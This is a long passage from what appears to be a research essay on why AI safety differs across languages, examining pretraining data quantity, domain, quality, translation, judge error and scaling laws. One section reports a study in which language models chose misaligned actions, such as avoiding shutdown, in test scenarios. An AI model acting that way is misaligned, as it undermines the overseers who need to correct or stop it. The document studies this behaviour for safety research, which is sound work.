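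Even this comparison might not hold the amount of pretraining data constant, because a model may have been trained on more Serbian in one script than in the other. The problem is worse for other languages. Malay speakers now write mostly in Latin letters, and the two Punjabi scripts largely follow the border between India and Pakistan. People may also use each script for different purposes. In Serbia, Cyrillic is the official script, while much of the informal web is in Latin letters.

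## What the text in each language is about

Serbia's split between official Cyrillic and informal Latin text is a small example of how languages differ in more than the amount of text they have. They also differ in what the text is about and how much of it is garbled or mislabelled. Researchers call the subject matter and style of a body of text its domain. A billion words of news, textbooks and advice forums would probably prepare a model for questions about poisons or fraud better than a billion words of scripture. Two languages with the same amount of text can therefore prepare a model very differently for a safety test.

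### Bibles, encyclopedias and machine translation

*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes an open pretraining dataset built from nearly 100 snapshots of Common Crawl. It holds about 5 billion documents in 1,868 language-script pairs. In 1,320 of these pairs, or about 70%, more than half of the documents come from Bible sites or Wikipedia and its sister projects. Bible sites account for most of this material.

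Most of those 1,320 languages have far less text in the dataset than the languages used in safety tests. The dataset has 22 million documents in Hindi and 1.2 million in Swahili. The Bible has 1,189 chapters, so even a dozen translations with one page per chapter would fill only about 1% of the Swahili portion, although religious sites also publish much besides scripture. The 70% figure is therefore much more informative about languages that safety researchers have hardly begun to test than about Swahili or Hausa.

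The mix of subjects seems to change with the amount of text among larger languages too. Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025), in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, looked at where the text in 193 languages came from. The larger collections drew on a wide range of sites, while the smaller ones contained more Wikipedia and religious text. Domain is therefore a confound, since a researcher who compares Spanish with a much smaller language is also comparing a broad sample of the web with a narrow one.

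Sometimes a single source supplies much of a language's text. *KréyoLID From Language Identification Towards Language Mining* (2025) examined web text in French-based creoles. One language activist had written much of the Mauritian Creole text, and one local newspaper dominated the text from Réunion. *Lost in Translation* (2023) reports that Cebuano and Waray, two languages of the Philippines, have some of the largest Wikipedias by article count because a single bot translated most of the articles.

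The quality of the text is just as uneven. In *MameLoshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) checked the Yiddish portion of mC4, a widely used multilingual dataset, and found that only 42.2% of its pages came from known Yiddish sources. At least 29.8% appeared to be machine-translated, often from websites automatically translated into many languages, and 21.9% were in Hebrew, which uses the same alphabet. Relying on mC4's page count could therefore overstate the amount of genuine Yiddish by a factor of more than two.

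Mislabelling also affects other languages. Burchell and colleagues read random samples in 22 languages. Usually no more than 3% of the texts were in the wrong language, but the figure was 31% for Asturian and 11% for Scottish Gaelic. Penedo and colleagues' dataset lists 3.4 gigabytes of Middle High German, which nobody has spoken for about 500 years, and only 3.1 gigabytes of Swahili. Much of the Middle High German is presumably mislabelled.

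Cleaning up a text collection can change which subjects it covers. Katz and colleagues assembled a better Yiddish corpus of 915 million words, about 79% of them from digitized books, and trained Llama 3.1 8B further on it. The resulting model outperformed open models of similar size on Yiddish tasks and wrote more natural Yiddish. But most of the books are literature, history and essays from the past century, so such a model might understand Yiddish well but have been trained on little Yiddish text about phishing or synthetic drugs.

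The subject matter of the text also makes it harder to test Soares's prediction against Millidge's. Religious text contains a lot of moral instruction and very little chemistry or computer security. A model that learned a language largely from scripture might therefore recognize wrongdoing in that language before it could competently help with it. Millidge's argument also implies this result, but here the cause would be an unusual mix of subjects, so it wouldn't show that values are generally easier to learn than skills.

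Pretraining on the same documents in every language would remove differences in subject matter. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) translated a high-quality English web dataset sentence by sentence and trained a model from scratch on the resulting ten-language mixture. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) extends this kind of data to a trillion tokens and 36 languages. If a model is trained only on parallel text, its Welsh and French data cover the same subjects, so a safety gap between the two languages couldn't come from subject matter. It could still come from translation quality, which is probably worse in Welsh.

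### Writing about AI

Text about AI may affect safety more directly than text about most other subjects. *Alignment Pretraining* tested whether a model behaves like the AI systems described in its pretraining data. The study trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the text about AI. The first model was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, most discussion of AI was filtered out, and about 9% of the pretraining data was replaced with other text. The last two were trained on ordinary web text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

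They then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The misaligned action would help with almost any goal, for example by letting an AI avoid being shut down. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, and the researchers held out the other 1,503 to test whether any effect would generalize. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

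| Text about AI in pretraining | Scenarios the documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, and the effect carried over to scenarios that the documents didn't cover. It also lasted through later training. After the researchers gave all four models the same supervised tuning and DPO, and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. However, the safety examples in that later training dealt mostly with misuse and toxic language, and examples about deception or power-seeking might have closed more of the gap. The model trained on documents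 about badly behaved AI also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary model, so the effect of pretraining is less simple than the table suggests.

These results suggest two possibilities for languages in which people write little about AI. If a model's behavior as an AI assistant depended only on training text in the language of the conversation, a model trained on no Yoruba writing about AI might behave in Yoruba like the models in the filtered condition, which gave better results than ordinary web text. But if a developer adds many English documents about well-behaved AI and none in Yoruba, a Yoruba speaker might miss most of the benefit. The Petri study's higher scheming scores outside English and Chinese fit the second possibility better, but that study didn't measure what text about AI was in its model's training data in any language.

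A model may also form a single idea of how an AI assistant behaves and apply it in every language. The gap would then be small wherever the model understands the scenario. Researchers could check this by adding the good examples in only one language and testing the model on the scenarios in several others. They wouldn't need to repeat all of pretraining, because adding the documents during the last 10% produced most of the benefit. We don't know whether these documents make a model more likely to refuse a request for poison, since choosing between two actions in a story about an AI is a different kind of behaviour.

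The amount of good writing a language would need is uncertain. The synthetic documents added about 5 billion tokens during the main stage, probably several times as much text as the 570 million words of Swahili that Penedo and colleagues collected. A few million words of Swahili might be enough if the share of a language's text matters, but if the total matters, almost all of the writing would have to come from translation, a model or transfer.

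### Government-controlled media

A study of chatbots' political answers suggests that the content of pretraining text can matter apart from its quantity. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues argue that governments affect chatbots by shaping the text that AI companies collect, even when they have no control over those companies. The researchers searched CulturaX, an open pretraining dataset, for articles that Chinese authorities had scripted or curated. About 1.64% of its Chinese documents shared long passages with such articles, 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

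An overall percentage can therefore hide a heavy concentration on one topic, which probably matters for safety too. How a model answers a question about poisoning in Hausa may depend more on the number of Hausa pages about pesticides than on the total number of Hausa pages, but the usual measures of dose count only the total.

Waight and colleagues then ran an experiment that kept the language and the number of documents the same. They trained copies of Llama 2 13B further on one of three Chinese collections: news that the government had scripted, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of web text. They then gave each copy the same English tuning. All three collections made answers about Chinese politics more favourable to the government, but the scripted news had the strongest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable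 answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. The effect spread most to Japanese and traditional Chinese, which share many tokens with simplified Chinese.

The experiment shows that the content of the text matters even when the amount is held constant, but it may not show how much content matters in an ordinary model. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* cautions that recently added documents probably influence a model more than earlier ones. A few thousand articles at the end of training may have more effect than the same articles scattered through trillions of tokens.

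To see whether the pattern holds beyond China, they chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of a language's speakers. They asked two ChatGPT models and two Claude models political questions about each country, in that language and in English. GPT-4o judged which of the ChatGPT answers were more favourable to those in power, and Claude Opus did the same for the Claude answers. Both judges were among the four models tested, so each also rated its own answers. Where the press was less free, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable than those in English. In the countries with the freest press, they were about as favourable as the English answers or slightly less so. The models in the published results have since been retired, but Good Authority reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5.

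This comparison between countries is itself a natural experiment, with press freedom as the treatment. It may be confounded, as natural experiments often are, because countries with a freer press may also have more text online. But the two don't always go together. Measured by disk size, Penedo and colleagues found about twice as much Vietnamese or Turkish text as Danish, and about thirty times as much as Icelandic, although the press is much freer in Denmark and Iceland. An effect of quantity alone would therefore order the languages differently from an effect of press freedom, and a regression on 37 languages has some chance of distinguishing the two.

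These results show that a model's behaviour can differ between languages because of what speakers of each language were free to publish. They don't explain why models refuse less often in Yoruba, since praising a government is different from helping someone commit a crime. But what gets published in a language could also affect safety. For example, a model might be worse at recognizing incitement against a minority in a language whose newspapers routinely print it.

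### Values expressed in different languages

Using refusal rates to measure safety assumes that each request has a right response. Many questions have no right answer, and a model may respond to them differently in different languages without being safer in one than in another. Values are therefore worth measuring separately from refusals.

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) is the largest such comparison by number of languages. It tested 19 models in 107 languages on whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. The dilemmas varied the species, sex, age, fitness, social status and number of those at risk. The models' choices were compared with about 40 million human answers from the Moral Machine, an earlier online experiment, taking into account where each language's speakers live.

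They also tested whether agreement with people depends on how much text a language has. Agreement varied between languages, but scores were fairly similar in major and minor languages, and they found no strong evidence of what they call "language inequality". At first sight, the amount of text makes little difference to agreement, across ten times as many languages as most safety studies have.

The result is weaker evidence than one might expect from the number of languages. Very few of the models agreed well with people overall, and a model that agrees poorly in English has less room to get worse in Yoruba. The human answers also differ between countries, so the models were not compared with the same answers in every language. The prompts began the model's answer to force a choice, which left it no room to refuse. Jin and colleagues used Google Translate and had people check translations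 in only 44 of the languages. Even so, the lack of a clear link is a reason not to assume that every kind of behaviour gets worse as text becomes scarcer.

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, covers 309,815 real conversations in which people gave Claude a subjective task, such as commenting on a business plan. The sample drew equally on three Claude models and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. A Claude model labelled each response with the values it expressed, from a list of 339, and the researchers reduced these labels to four scales. They adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed.

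Claude's responses differed most between languages on a scale from warmth to rigour. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it more often encouraged users and affirmed their ideas, and most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. A Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker might therefore get different impressions of the same business plan.

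Scores varied less on the scale closest to safety, which runs from deference to caution. Claude was most cautious in English and most deferential in Arabic. This is consistent with Anthropic's system card results, in which Claude refused slightly more often in Hindi than in English, because caution here includes things like pointing out risks in ordinary conversations. A model can do less of that and still refuse openly harmful requests more often.

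Anthropic suggests two explanations. Training Claude to express consistent values may work better in languages with more data, or the text in some languages may contain more professional writing, which expresses different values. The company doesn't know how much either contributes, or how much of the variation is desirable. Russian and Hindi, the extremes on the warmth scale, partly fit the first explanation, since Penedo and colleagues found more than 50 times as many words of Russian as of Hindi. But speakers of the two languages may also expect different manners from an adviser, in which case training on more Hindi text would make Claude warmer.

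According to The Decoder, the four scales capture only about 15% of the variation that remains after the adjustments. It also reports that the labels came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models in the study, and that Anthropic couldn't fully rule out bias between languages. If Sonnet mistakes ordinary Hindi politeness for warmth, part of the measured difference between languages comes from the labeling.

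### Translation and local harms

Nearly every comparison in this field uses requests translated from English, so the quality of the test also varies by language. A bad translation can make a request harmless, as when the Bengali version of "hot-wire a car" became a question about warming one up. It can also make a harmful request so confusing that the model misses its purpose. Translators are harder to find and translation software is worse for languages with little text, so these errors probably become more common as the amount of pretraining data falls.

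Even a correctly translated request may be a poor test. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, a January 2026 report by Vij, Chua and colleagues, describes how AI safety institutes and other public bodies from several countries tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B in English and nine other languages. Native speakers checked the translations, but some requests still contained English names or referred to Japanese media figures whom speakers of other languages might not know. Vij and colleagues conclude that literal translation isn't enough and that testers should adapt requests to each culture.

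Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in the other languages than in English, with the share of acceptable responses within roughly 10–15% of the English result. The gap also appeared in Mandarin and Japanese, which have plenty of text. The totals combine plain requests with attempts to override a model's instructions, which made up 251 of the 699 test items in the full set.

Some harmful requests rarely occur in English, such as a request to spread a rumour about a particular ethnic militia or to write a slur that only local people would recognize. A benchmark of requests translated from English leaves these out, so it may measure how well English safety training carries over to other languages without measuring how safe speakers of those languages are.

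Neuwinger and colleagues tried to include these harms in MSafeTemp. For each language, Gemma 4 produced a card listing local groups, events, organizations and institutions, then put suitable entries into the translated sentence frames. Other models checked that the results were harmful and natural. The table compares unsafe compliance on these localized requests with unsafe compliance on ordinary translations.

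| Model | HarmBench, translated | HarmBench, localized | Second set, translated | Second set, localized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.3% | 2.6% | 5.6% | 4.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 13.7% | 11.9% | 10.7% | 10.8% |
| Apertus-8B | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.5% | 8.7% |
| Apertus-70B | 13.0% | 6.0% | 14.2% | 9.3% |

Adding local details to requests made most models safer on average, even though English safety training might be expected to miss local harms. Perhaps naming a real extremist group makes the danger more obvious. The averages come from somewhat different sets of requests, but when Neuwinger and colleagues compared matching requests, most models were still safer with local details.

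When Neuwinger and colleagues changed only the details in the requests, not the wording, local and generic versions produced unsafe answers about equally often. But only 40–45% of the harmful behaviours that at least one version elicited appeared with both. They take this as evidence that localized requests uncover failures that translation alone misses.

That is probably true, but some of the disagreement may have nothing to do with culture. On the second set of requests, swapping one generic detail for another often turned a refusal into an unsafe answer, and testing only one version of each frame missed roughly half of the frames that could produce an unsafe answer. Two sets of generic details might therefore disagree nearly as often as a generic set and a local one. Comparing these two rates of disagreement would show how much the local content adds.

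In languages with little text, Gemma 4 had little writing from which to learn about local groups and events, so its cards may be least detailed where local knowledge matters most. Native or fluent speakers rated the requests 4.46 out of 5 for cultural fit, but they covered only 11 languages, with one or two raters per language. Each localized request kept the harm label of its English original, even though a local name can make the request much more serious.

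### How a judge's mistakes change the safety gap

Most large studies use another language model to judge whether a response is harmful. If that model is less accurate in Yoruba than in English, its mistakes can create a false safety gap between the two languages, or hide or reverse a real one.

Suppose p is the true share of harmful requests that a model answers with harmful content. The judge correctly flags a share s of those answers and wrongly flags a share f of the other responses. The study will then report

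measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose the judge catches 95% of harmful answers in English and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. In Yoruba, suppose it catches 70% and wrongly flags 8%. The table shows what a study would report for models that are equally safe in both languages.

| True rate in both languages | Measured in English | Measured in Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.9% | 9.2% |
| 20% | 20.6% | 20.4% |
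| 40% | 39.2% | 32.8% |

The very safe model appears less safe in Yoruba because most of its answers are harmless and the judge wrongly flags some of them. The least safe model appears safer in Yoruba because the judge misses so many of its harmful answers. The same judge could therefore produce opposite gaps for two models that have no real gap. This matters most for models with harmful-answer rates of a few percent, where a small share of false alarms can be larger than the rate being measured.

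The joint testing exercise found several kinds of response that a model judge might misclassify. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, models tended to avoid refusing outright because that would sound impolite. A judge that looks for a direct "no" could miss these refusals. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Swahili, some responses began with a warning and then gave partial harmful instructions, so a judge that gives too much weight to the opening could count them as safe. Made-up or incoherent answers were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. Vij and colleagues consider model judges a promising starting point but conclude that people still need to check their verdicts, particularly when the harm is subtle or the response gives mixed signals.

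Shen and colleagues translated responses into English before judging them, but a translator may turn a muddled answer into a fluent one or lose the dangerous detail. Judges from different companies are a better check on one model's peculiarities. Neuwinger and colleagues had two judges from another model family reassess 5,000 responses, and the direction of their main results stayed the same. But judges from different companies were probably all trained on little Yoruba, so they may make similar mistakes in it.

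If native speakers label a sample of responses in each language, researchers can estimate s and f and work backwards:

p = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

For the safest model in the example, the Yoruba figure of 9.2% becomes (0.092 − 0.08) / (0.70 − 0.08), or about 2%, which is the true rate. The correction depends on accurate estimates. If the speakers had estimated the false alarm rate at 6% instead of 8%, the same calculation would give 5%. Reliably distinguishing 6% from 8% takes a few thousand labelled responses in each language, and people also disagree about the labels. In the joint exercise, annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

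## How to measure the data a language receives

Researchers use at least four measures of how much pretraining data a language receives: its share of Common Crawl, its place in a published ranking of resources, its number of speakers, or a count of its documents, words or tokens. Random errors in these measures usually make the effect of the amount of data look weaker than it is. Errors that follow script or region can also create an apparent effect where there is none.

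### What the usual measures get wrong

Aziz and colleagues based their tiers on shares of Common Crawl, but developers filter that archive, and some use much more data from small languages than those shares would suggest. For *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) trained multilingual models on a trillion tokens each using UniMax, a sampling method that spreads training more evenly across languages. English has about 3,600 times as many tokens as Swahili in MADLAD-400, the web dataset they drew on, but only seven times as many in the mixture they trained on, where Russian and Icelandic had equal shares. Common Crawl shares would be a very poor guide to how much data these models received in each language.

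Mislabelled pages distort the counts most for small languages. *A New Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies* (2024) lists 1.8 billion documents in English and 143,000 in Pashto. If its language detector mislabelled one English document in 10,000, it would add 180,000 false documents to the counts for other languages, more than the total for Pashto.

English collections also contain text in other languages that was mislabeled as English. MADLAD-400 has 2.8 trillion tokens of English. If 0.1% of those were in other languages, that would be 2.8 billion tokens, more than three times the dataset's 770 million tokens of Swahili. Most of the mislabeled text would probably be in large languages such as Spanish. Still, a researcher who assumes that an "English-only" model saw no text in any other language will overestimate how much the model learned by transfer.

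Many papers sort languages by a ranking that Joshi and colleagues proposed in 2020, with six classes numbered from 0 to 5. It combines the amount of plain text, estimated by the number of Wikipedia articles, with the amount of labelled data, such as sentences that people have annotated for research. Both parts can misrepresent how much pretraining data a language has. Cebuano is in class 3 with Indonesian and Hebrew, although a bot produced most of its Wikipedia. Labelled data matters for many research tasks but makes up very little of pretraining data. Russian is in class 4 and French in class 5, although MADLAD-400 has almost twice as many Russian tokens as French ones.

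The number of speakers is easy to look up but, as Dutch and Yoruba show, is only loosely related to the amount of text. *FineWeb-2-fao* (2025), the Faroese part of the FineWeb-2 dataset, has about 95 million words, and Faroese has roughly 70,000 speakers. That is well over 1,000 words per speaker, compared with fewer than ten in the Swahili part. The number of speakers may still be worth recording as a separate variable, since it could affect how much effort a company puts into safety training.

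### Documents, words, bytes and tokens

Published counts of training text are the best of the four measures, but how much data a language appears to have depends on the unit. *DCAD-2000* (2025), a dataset covering more than 2,000 languages, reports counts in three units.

| Unit | English | Russian | Russian compared with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1.31 billion | 0.86 billion | 34% fewer |
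| Tokens | 1.21 trillion | 1.14 trillion | 6% fewer |
| Disk space | 5.66 terabytes | 8.40 terabytes | 48% more |

Cyrillic letters take two bytes each, which largely explains why Russian comes out ahead in disk space. The same effect can change which of two small languages appears to have more data. In *A New Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies*, Pashto takes up a third more bytes than Esperanto but has 15% fewer characters. Arnett and Bergen's correction for bytes would remove most of this distortion.

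Average document length varies by language. In FineWeb-2, by Penedo and colleagues' counts, it is about 840 words for Russian and about 510 for Hindi, so although Russian has 32 times as many documents as Hindi, it has 53 times as many words. Words are a poor unit for languages written without spaces. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), which describes the OSCAR dataset, counts anything between two spaces as a word and cautions that this may mislead for Chinese and Japanese.

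Models train on tokens, but different tokenizers can split the same Hindi web pages into different numbers of tokens.

Even when measured in the same unit, the amount of text in a small language can vary enormously between datasets built from similar web crawls. OSCAR has only 26 documents in Yoruba, containing 1,042 words. It has 23,418 documents in Yiddish, which has far fewer speakers. There was certainly more Yoruba on the web in 2022, so the Yoruba figure probably reflects how much the software recognized and kept. A researcher who used it to estimate how much pretraining data Yoruba receives would be too low by a factor of thousands.

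### Counting repeated text and other languages

Even a perfect count of Yoruba tokens would leave out the effects of repeated data and of text in other languages. Developers often train on the same small collection several times, and the model learns less from each repetition than from the last. Text in other languages also teaches the model something about Yoruba, as the results for Nigerian Pidgin suggest. ATLAS combines both effects in a single quantity called effective data.

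Longpre and colleagues ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. The training data covered more than 400 languages, and they evaluated the models in 48. They measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of unseen text, in a form that allows for differences between tokenizers. They then fitted this law to the results for each language:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D_eff^β

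L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D_eff the effective data. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because no model can predict text perfectly. A and B set the size of the penalties for too small a model and too little data, and α and β set how quickly those penalties shrink as N and D_eff grow. The researchers estimate these constants from the experiments. The exponents α and β are unrelated to the same Greek letters in Zhang and colleagues' safety model.

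The effective data for a target language t has three terms:

D_eff = S(D_t; U_t) + Σ τ_i × S(D_i; U_i) + τ_other × S(D_other; U_other)

The first term is the language's own text. The second adds up the contributions of a few other languages, each with its own weight, and the third combines all the remaining languages under one weight.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| D_t, D_i, D_other | Tokens of training in the target language, in language i, and in all remaining languages, counting repeats |
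| U_t, U_i, U_other | Unique tokens available in each of these |
| τ_i, τ_other | Transfer weights: how much one token of other text is worth in tokens of the target language |
| S | Saturation function, which discounts repeated text |
| λ | How quickly repeated text loses its value |

Longpre and colleagues gave separate weights to the three languages that appeared most often alongside the target language in their training mixtures. They also tried choosing the languages likely to help most, but this worked less well.

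The saturation function has two cases:

S(D; U) = D, if D ≤ U

S(D; U) = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ], if D > U

Every token counts in full during the model's first pass through the unique text. Each further pass adds less than the one before, and the total can never exceed U × (1 + 1/λ). If λ is 0.5, for example, the second pass is worth 79% of the first, the tenth is worth about 1%, and endless repetition could at most triple the value of the text.

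The UniMax models trained on about 7.2 billion Swahili tokens, making more than nine passes over 770 million unique ones. If λ were 0.5, this discount would reduce those 7.2 billion tokens to the equivalent of about 2.3 billion. It would not affect Russian, which had 705 billion unique tokens.

The law also predicts diminishing returns from more data. For models trained only on Hindi, the fitted data penalty is about 0.42 with 7.9 billion tokens, which is all the Hindi in MADLAD-400. Ten times as much text would lower the penalty, and therefore the loss, by 0.25, to 0.17. Another tenfold increase would lower it by only 0.10, to 0.07. A logarithmic scale is therefore better for plotting the amount of data, because on an ordinary scale nearly all languages would crowd together at the left and the rest of the curve would look flat.

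Losses are harder to compare between languages than within one. For models trained on a single language, the fitted value of E, the loss that would always remain, is 1.08 for Chinese, 0.67 for English and 0.52 for Hindi. For Swahili it is 0.00, which can't be right, because it would mean that a large enough model could predict Swahili text perfectly. The experiments had so little unique Swahili text that they probably couldn't separate E from the loss that more data would remove.

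### How much better the law fits

Longpre and colleagues tested the law on training runs they had left out when fitting it. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average loss, and negative for worse ones. The table shows results for multilingual training, averaged across eight target languages, including Hindi and Swahili.

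| Data that the law counts | Random sample of runs | Largest models | New language mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target language only | 0.70 | −0.75 | 0.64 |
| Plus all other languages under one weight | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Plus separate weights for three languages | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

A scaling law for a language fits much better when it also counts training text in other languages. A law based only on the target language's own text fails completely for the largest models, so a researcher who knows only how much Hindi a multilingual model was trained on can't reliably predict how well it will model Hindi. Which other languages the model was trained on also matters, but mainly for language mixtures unlike those used to fit the law.

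This is strong evidence that counting only the text in a language is the wrong way to measure the data that contributes to a model's capability in it. The evidence is weaker for the languages with the largest safety gaps, because Swahili is the only African language among the eight and 770 million tokens is far more than most low-resource languages have.

### Which languages help each other

The transfer weights matter most for languages with little text of their own, so it is worth asking how well anyone knows them. Longpre and colleagues measured transfer directly by training two models with 2 billion parameters. One saw only the target language, and the other saw the target language and a source language in equal parts. They recorded the loss of the first model after 42 billion tokens and counted how many tokens the second needed to match it. The transfer score is

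score = 2 − (tokens the bilingual model needed) / (42 billion)

A score of 0 means that the bilingual model needed 84 billion tokens, half in the target language and half in the source language, so the source language neither helped nor hurt. A positive score means that it helped, and a negative score means that it hurt.

The mean score was −0.23 for pairs of languages that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. Both means are negative, so adding a second language slowed learning on average. By the formula, the bilingual model needed about 12% more text in the target language when the scripts matched and about 20% more when they didn't. Script is therefore a confound that also seems to affect the size of the dose.

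Other languages may add to the effective data even when scores are negative, because each score probably combines two opposing effects. Two languages can share knowledge, but they also compete for space in the same model, and 2 billion parameters is not much space. Scores improved in larger models and when training was shorter. Longpre and colleagues separated the two effects in another set of experiments. They estimate that a developer who quadruples the number of languages can keep the loss in each one the same with 32% less text per language, but only by making the model 1.4 times as large. The same Yoruba text can therefore be a different effective dose in a small model than in a large one.

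The scores for individual pairs vary widely. English was among the five most helpful sources for 19 of 30 target languages, ahead of French with 16 and Spanish with 13. Urdu and Pashto had strongly negative scores with every other language. How much one language helped another also didn't predict how much the second helped the first (the correlation across all pairs was −0.11).

Most of these scores are estimates, because Longpre and colleagues measured transfer directly only among ten languages, all with plenty of text except perhaps Hindi. For the rest, they tuned a multilingual model on one language at a time, recorded how its loss changed in the others, and used a statistical model to convert these changes into scores. The estimates matched the measured scores well (R² of 0.85), but none of the measured pairs included an African language.

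In *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies*, Harmsen, Garst and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the scores from databases of grammar. On 24 of the languages, their predictions had a correlation of 0.71 with the published scores when one language in each pair was new to the method. When both were new, the correlation fell to 0.41, which accounts for about a sixth of the variation. Predictions from simpler facts, such as script, family and region, did almost as well, with a correlation of 0.62 when one language was new.

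Harmsen and colleagues also asked why English is such a helpful source. It had the highest average score of the 24 languages, at a near-neutral −0.005. After they adjusted for the number of Wikipedia articles, script, and how closely related and how far apart the languages are, English was no longer first. Marathi and Filipino ranked highest, though the top language changed from run to run. English may therefore help other languages mainly because it has so much good text, rather than because of its grammar. The adjustment is rough and relies on the same partly estimated scores.

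### Two languages with the same effective data

Transfer from English can change how much data a language effectively receives. In an invented example, a model trains on 1,000 billion tokens of English and smaller amounts of two other languages, with no text repeated. Language A has 1 billion tokens of its own and resembles English, so each English token counts as 0.01 of a token of A. Language B has 10 billion tokens but is less like English, so each English token counts as only 0.001 of a token of B. With transfer included, each language receives the equivalent of 11 billion tokens of its own text, although B has ten times as much text as A.

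| | Own text | Contribution from English | Effective data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 1 billion | 1,000 billion × 0.01 = 10 billion | 11 billion |
| Language B | 10 billion | 1,000 billion × 0.001 = 1 billion | 11 billion |

Language B has ten times as much text of its own, but the two languages have the same effective data. If the model were equally safe in both, a researcher who counted only each language's own text would see a tenfold difference in data with no effect on safety, and might conclude that pretraining data doesn't matter. But the data-abundance view predicts equal safety here, because the effective data is the same.

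Transfer also narrows the range of doses. Suppose three languages have 0.1, 1 and 10 billion tokens of their own, and transfer at a weight of 0.01 adds the equivalent of 10 billion tokens to each. Their effective data would be 10.1, 11 and 20 billion tokens, so a hundredfold difference in text would become about a twofold difference in dose. With so narrow a range, a natural experiment would need very precise measurements of safety to detect any effect.

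The less text a language has of its own, the more its effective data depends on the weight. If the weight for language A were 0.02, its effective data would be 21 billion tokens, and at 0.005 it would be 6 billion. The same doubling or halving for language B would give 12 or 10.5 billion. Researchers most want to know the effective data for languages like Yoruba, but they would have to rely on the weight to estimate it, and the weight is the number they know least well.

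If researchers chose the weights after seeing the safety results, they could use the weights to explain away awkward findings, as they could with the threshold. They should therefore estimate the weights from how well models predict text, and fix them before looking at any safety results.

### Why Apertus is a good test case

Companies with closed models publish almost none of the numbers that even a good formula needs, and makers of downloadable models often publish little more. Meta, for example, disclosed that about 8% of Llama 3's training tokens were not in English, but not how much of that was Hindi.

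Apertus, the Swiss model family, is much better documented. In *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe models of 8 and 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. They released the training code, the scripts that rebuild the data and checkpoints saved during training. They also released the data for later tuning, which covers 149 languages, so researchers can count both pretraining text and safety examples by language.

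Nearly all of Apertus's non-English text came from FineWeb-2. Apertus kept the languages in their natural proportions, unlike the UniMax models. The table gives counts for eight languages before Apertus took its sample.

| Language | Documents | Share of non-English documents | What Apertus kept at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 605.5 million | 13.26% | Best third |
| Mandarin Chinese | 578.3 million | 12.66% | Best third |
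| Spanish | 405.6 million | 8.88% | Best third |
| Turkish | 88.8 million | 1.94% | Best third |
| Korean | 58.2 million | 1.27% | Random third |
| Hindi | 20.6 million | 0.45% | Random third |
| Bengali | 14.1 million | 0.31% | Random third |
| Latvian | 7.8 million | 0.17% | Random third |

The published list stops at Latvian, the fortieth language. The roughly 1,770 languages below it share 2.4% of the documents, an average of about 62,000 each. Other FineWeb-2 counts extend the range down to 1.2 million documents for Swahili and 262,000 for Faroese. The number of documents falls by a factor of about 2,300 from Russian to Faroese, a wide enough range to draw a curve.

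These counts allow a rough estimate of how many tokens the model saw in each language. Based on the sizes of the datasets in each of the five training stages, the 70-billion-parameter model trained on about 5.8 trillion tokens of FineWeb-2. If Hindi documents are of average length, about 26 billion of those tokens were Hindi. On the same assumption, Swahili received about 1.5 billion tokens, while English received more than 8 trillion. The model went through the multilingual text only about 1.4 times in the first three stages, so the saturation function would change these figures very little.

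Apertus also makes token counts easier to compare across languages. Its developers tested four tokenizers on 55 languages and chose the one for which the number of tokens needed to encode a text varied least between languages. Some inequality remains, but the amounts of content in a Hindi token and a Spanish token should be closer than they would be with the other three.

Data quality rises with quantity across languages. For the 20 languages with the most resources, software picked out the best third of the documents, and later the best tenth. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) confirms that the other languages got random samples of the same proportions. Danish and Norwegian offer a way to check how much this matters, because they are very similar in writing and have 43.0 and 35.5 million documents respectively. Apertus got the best third of the Danish documents but a random third of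 the Norwegian ones, so a clear difference in safety between them would suggest that quality matters.

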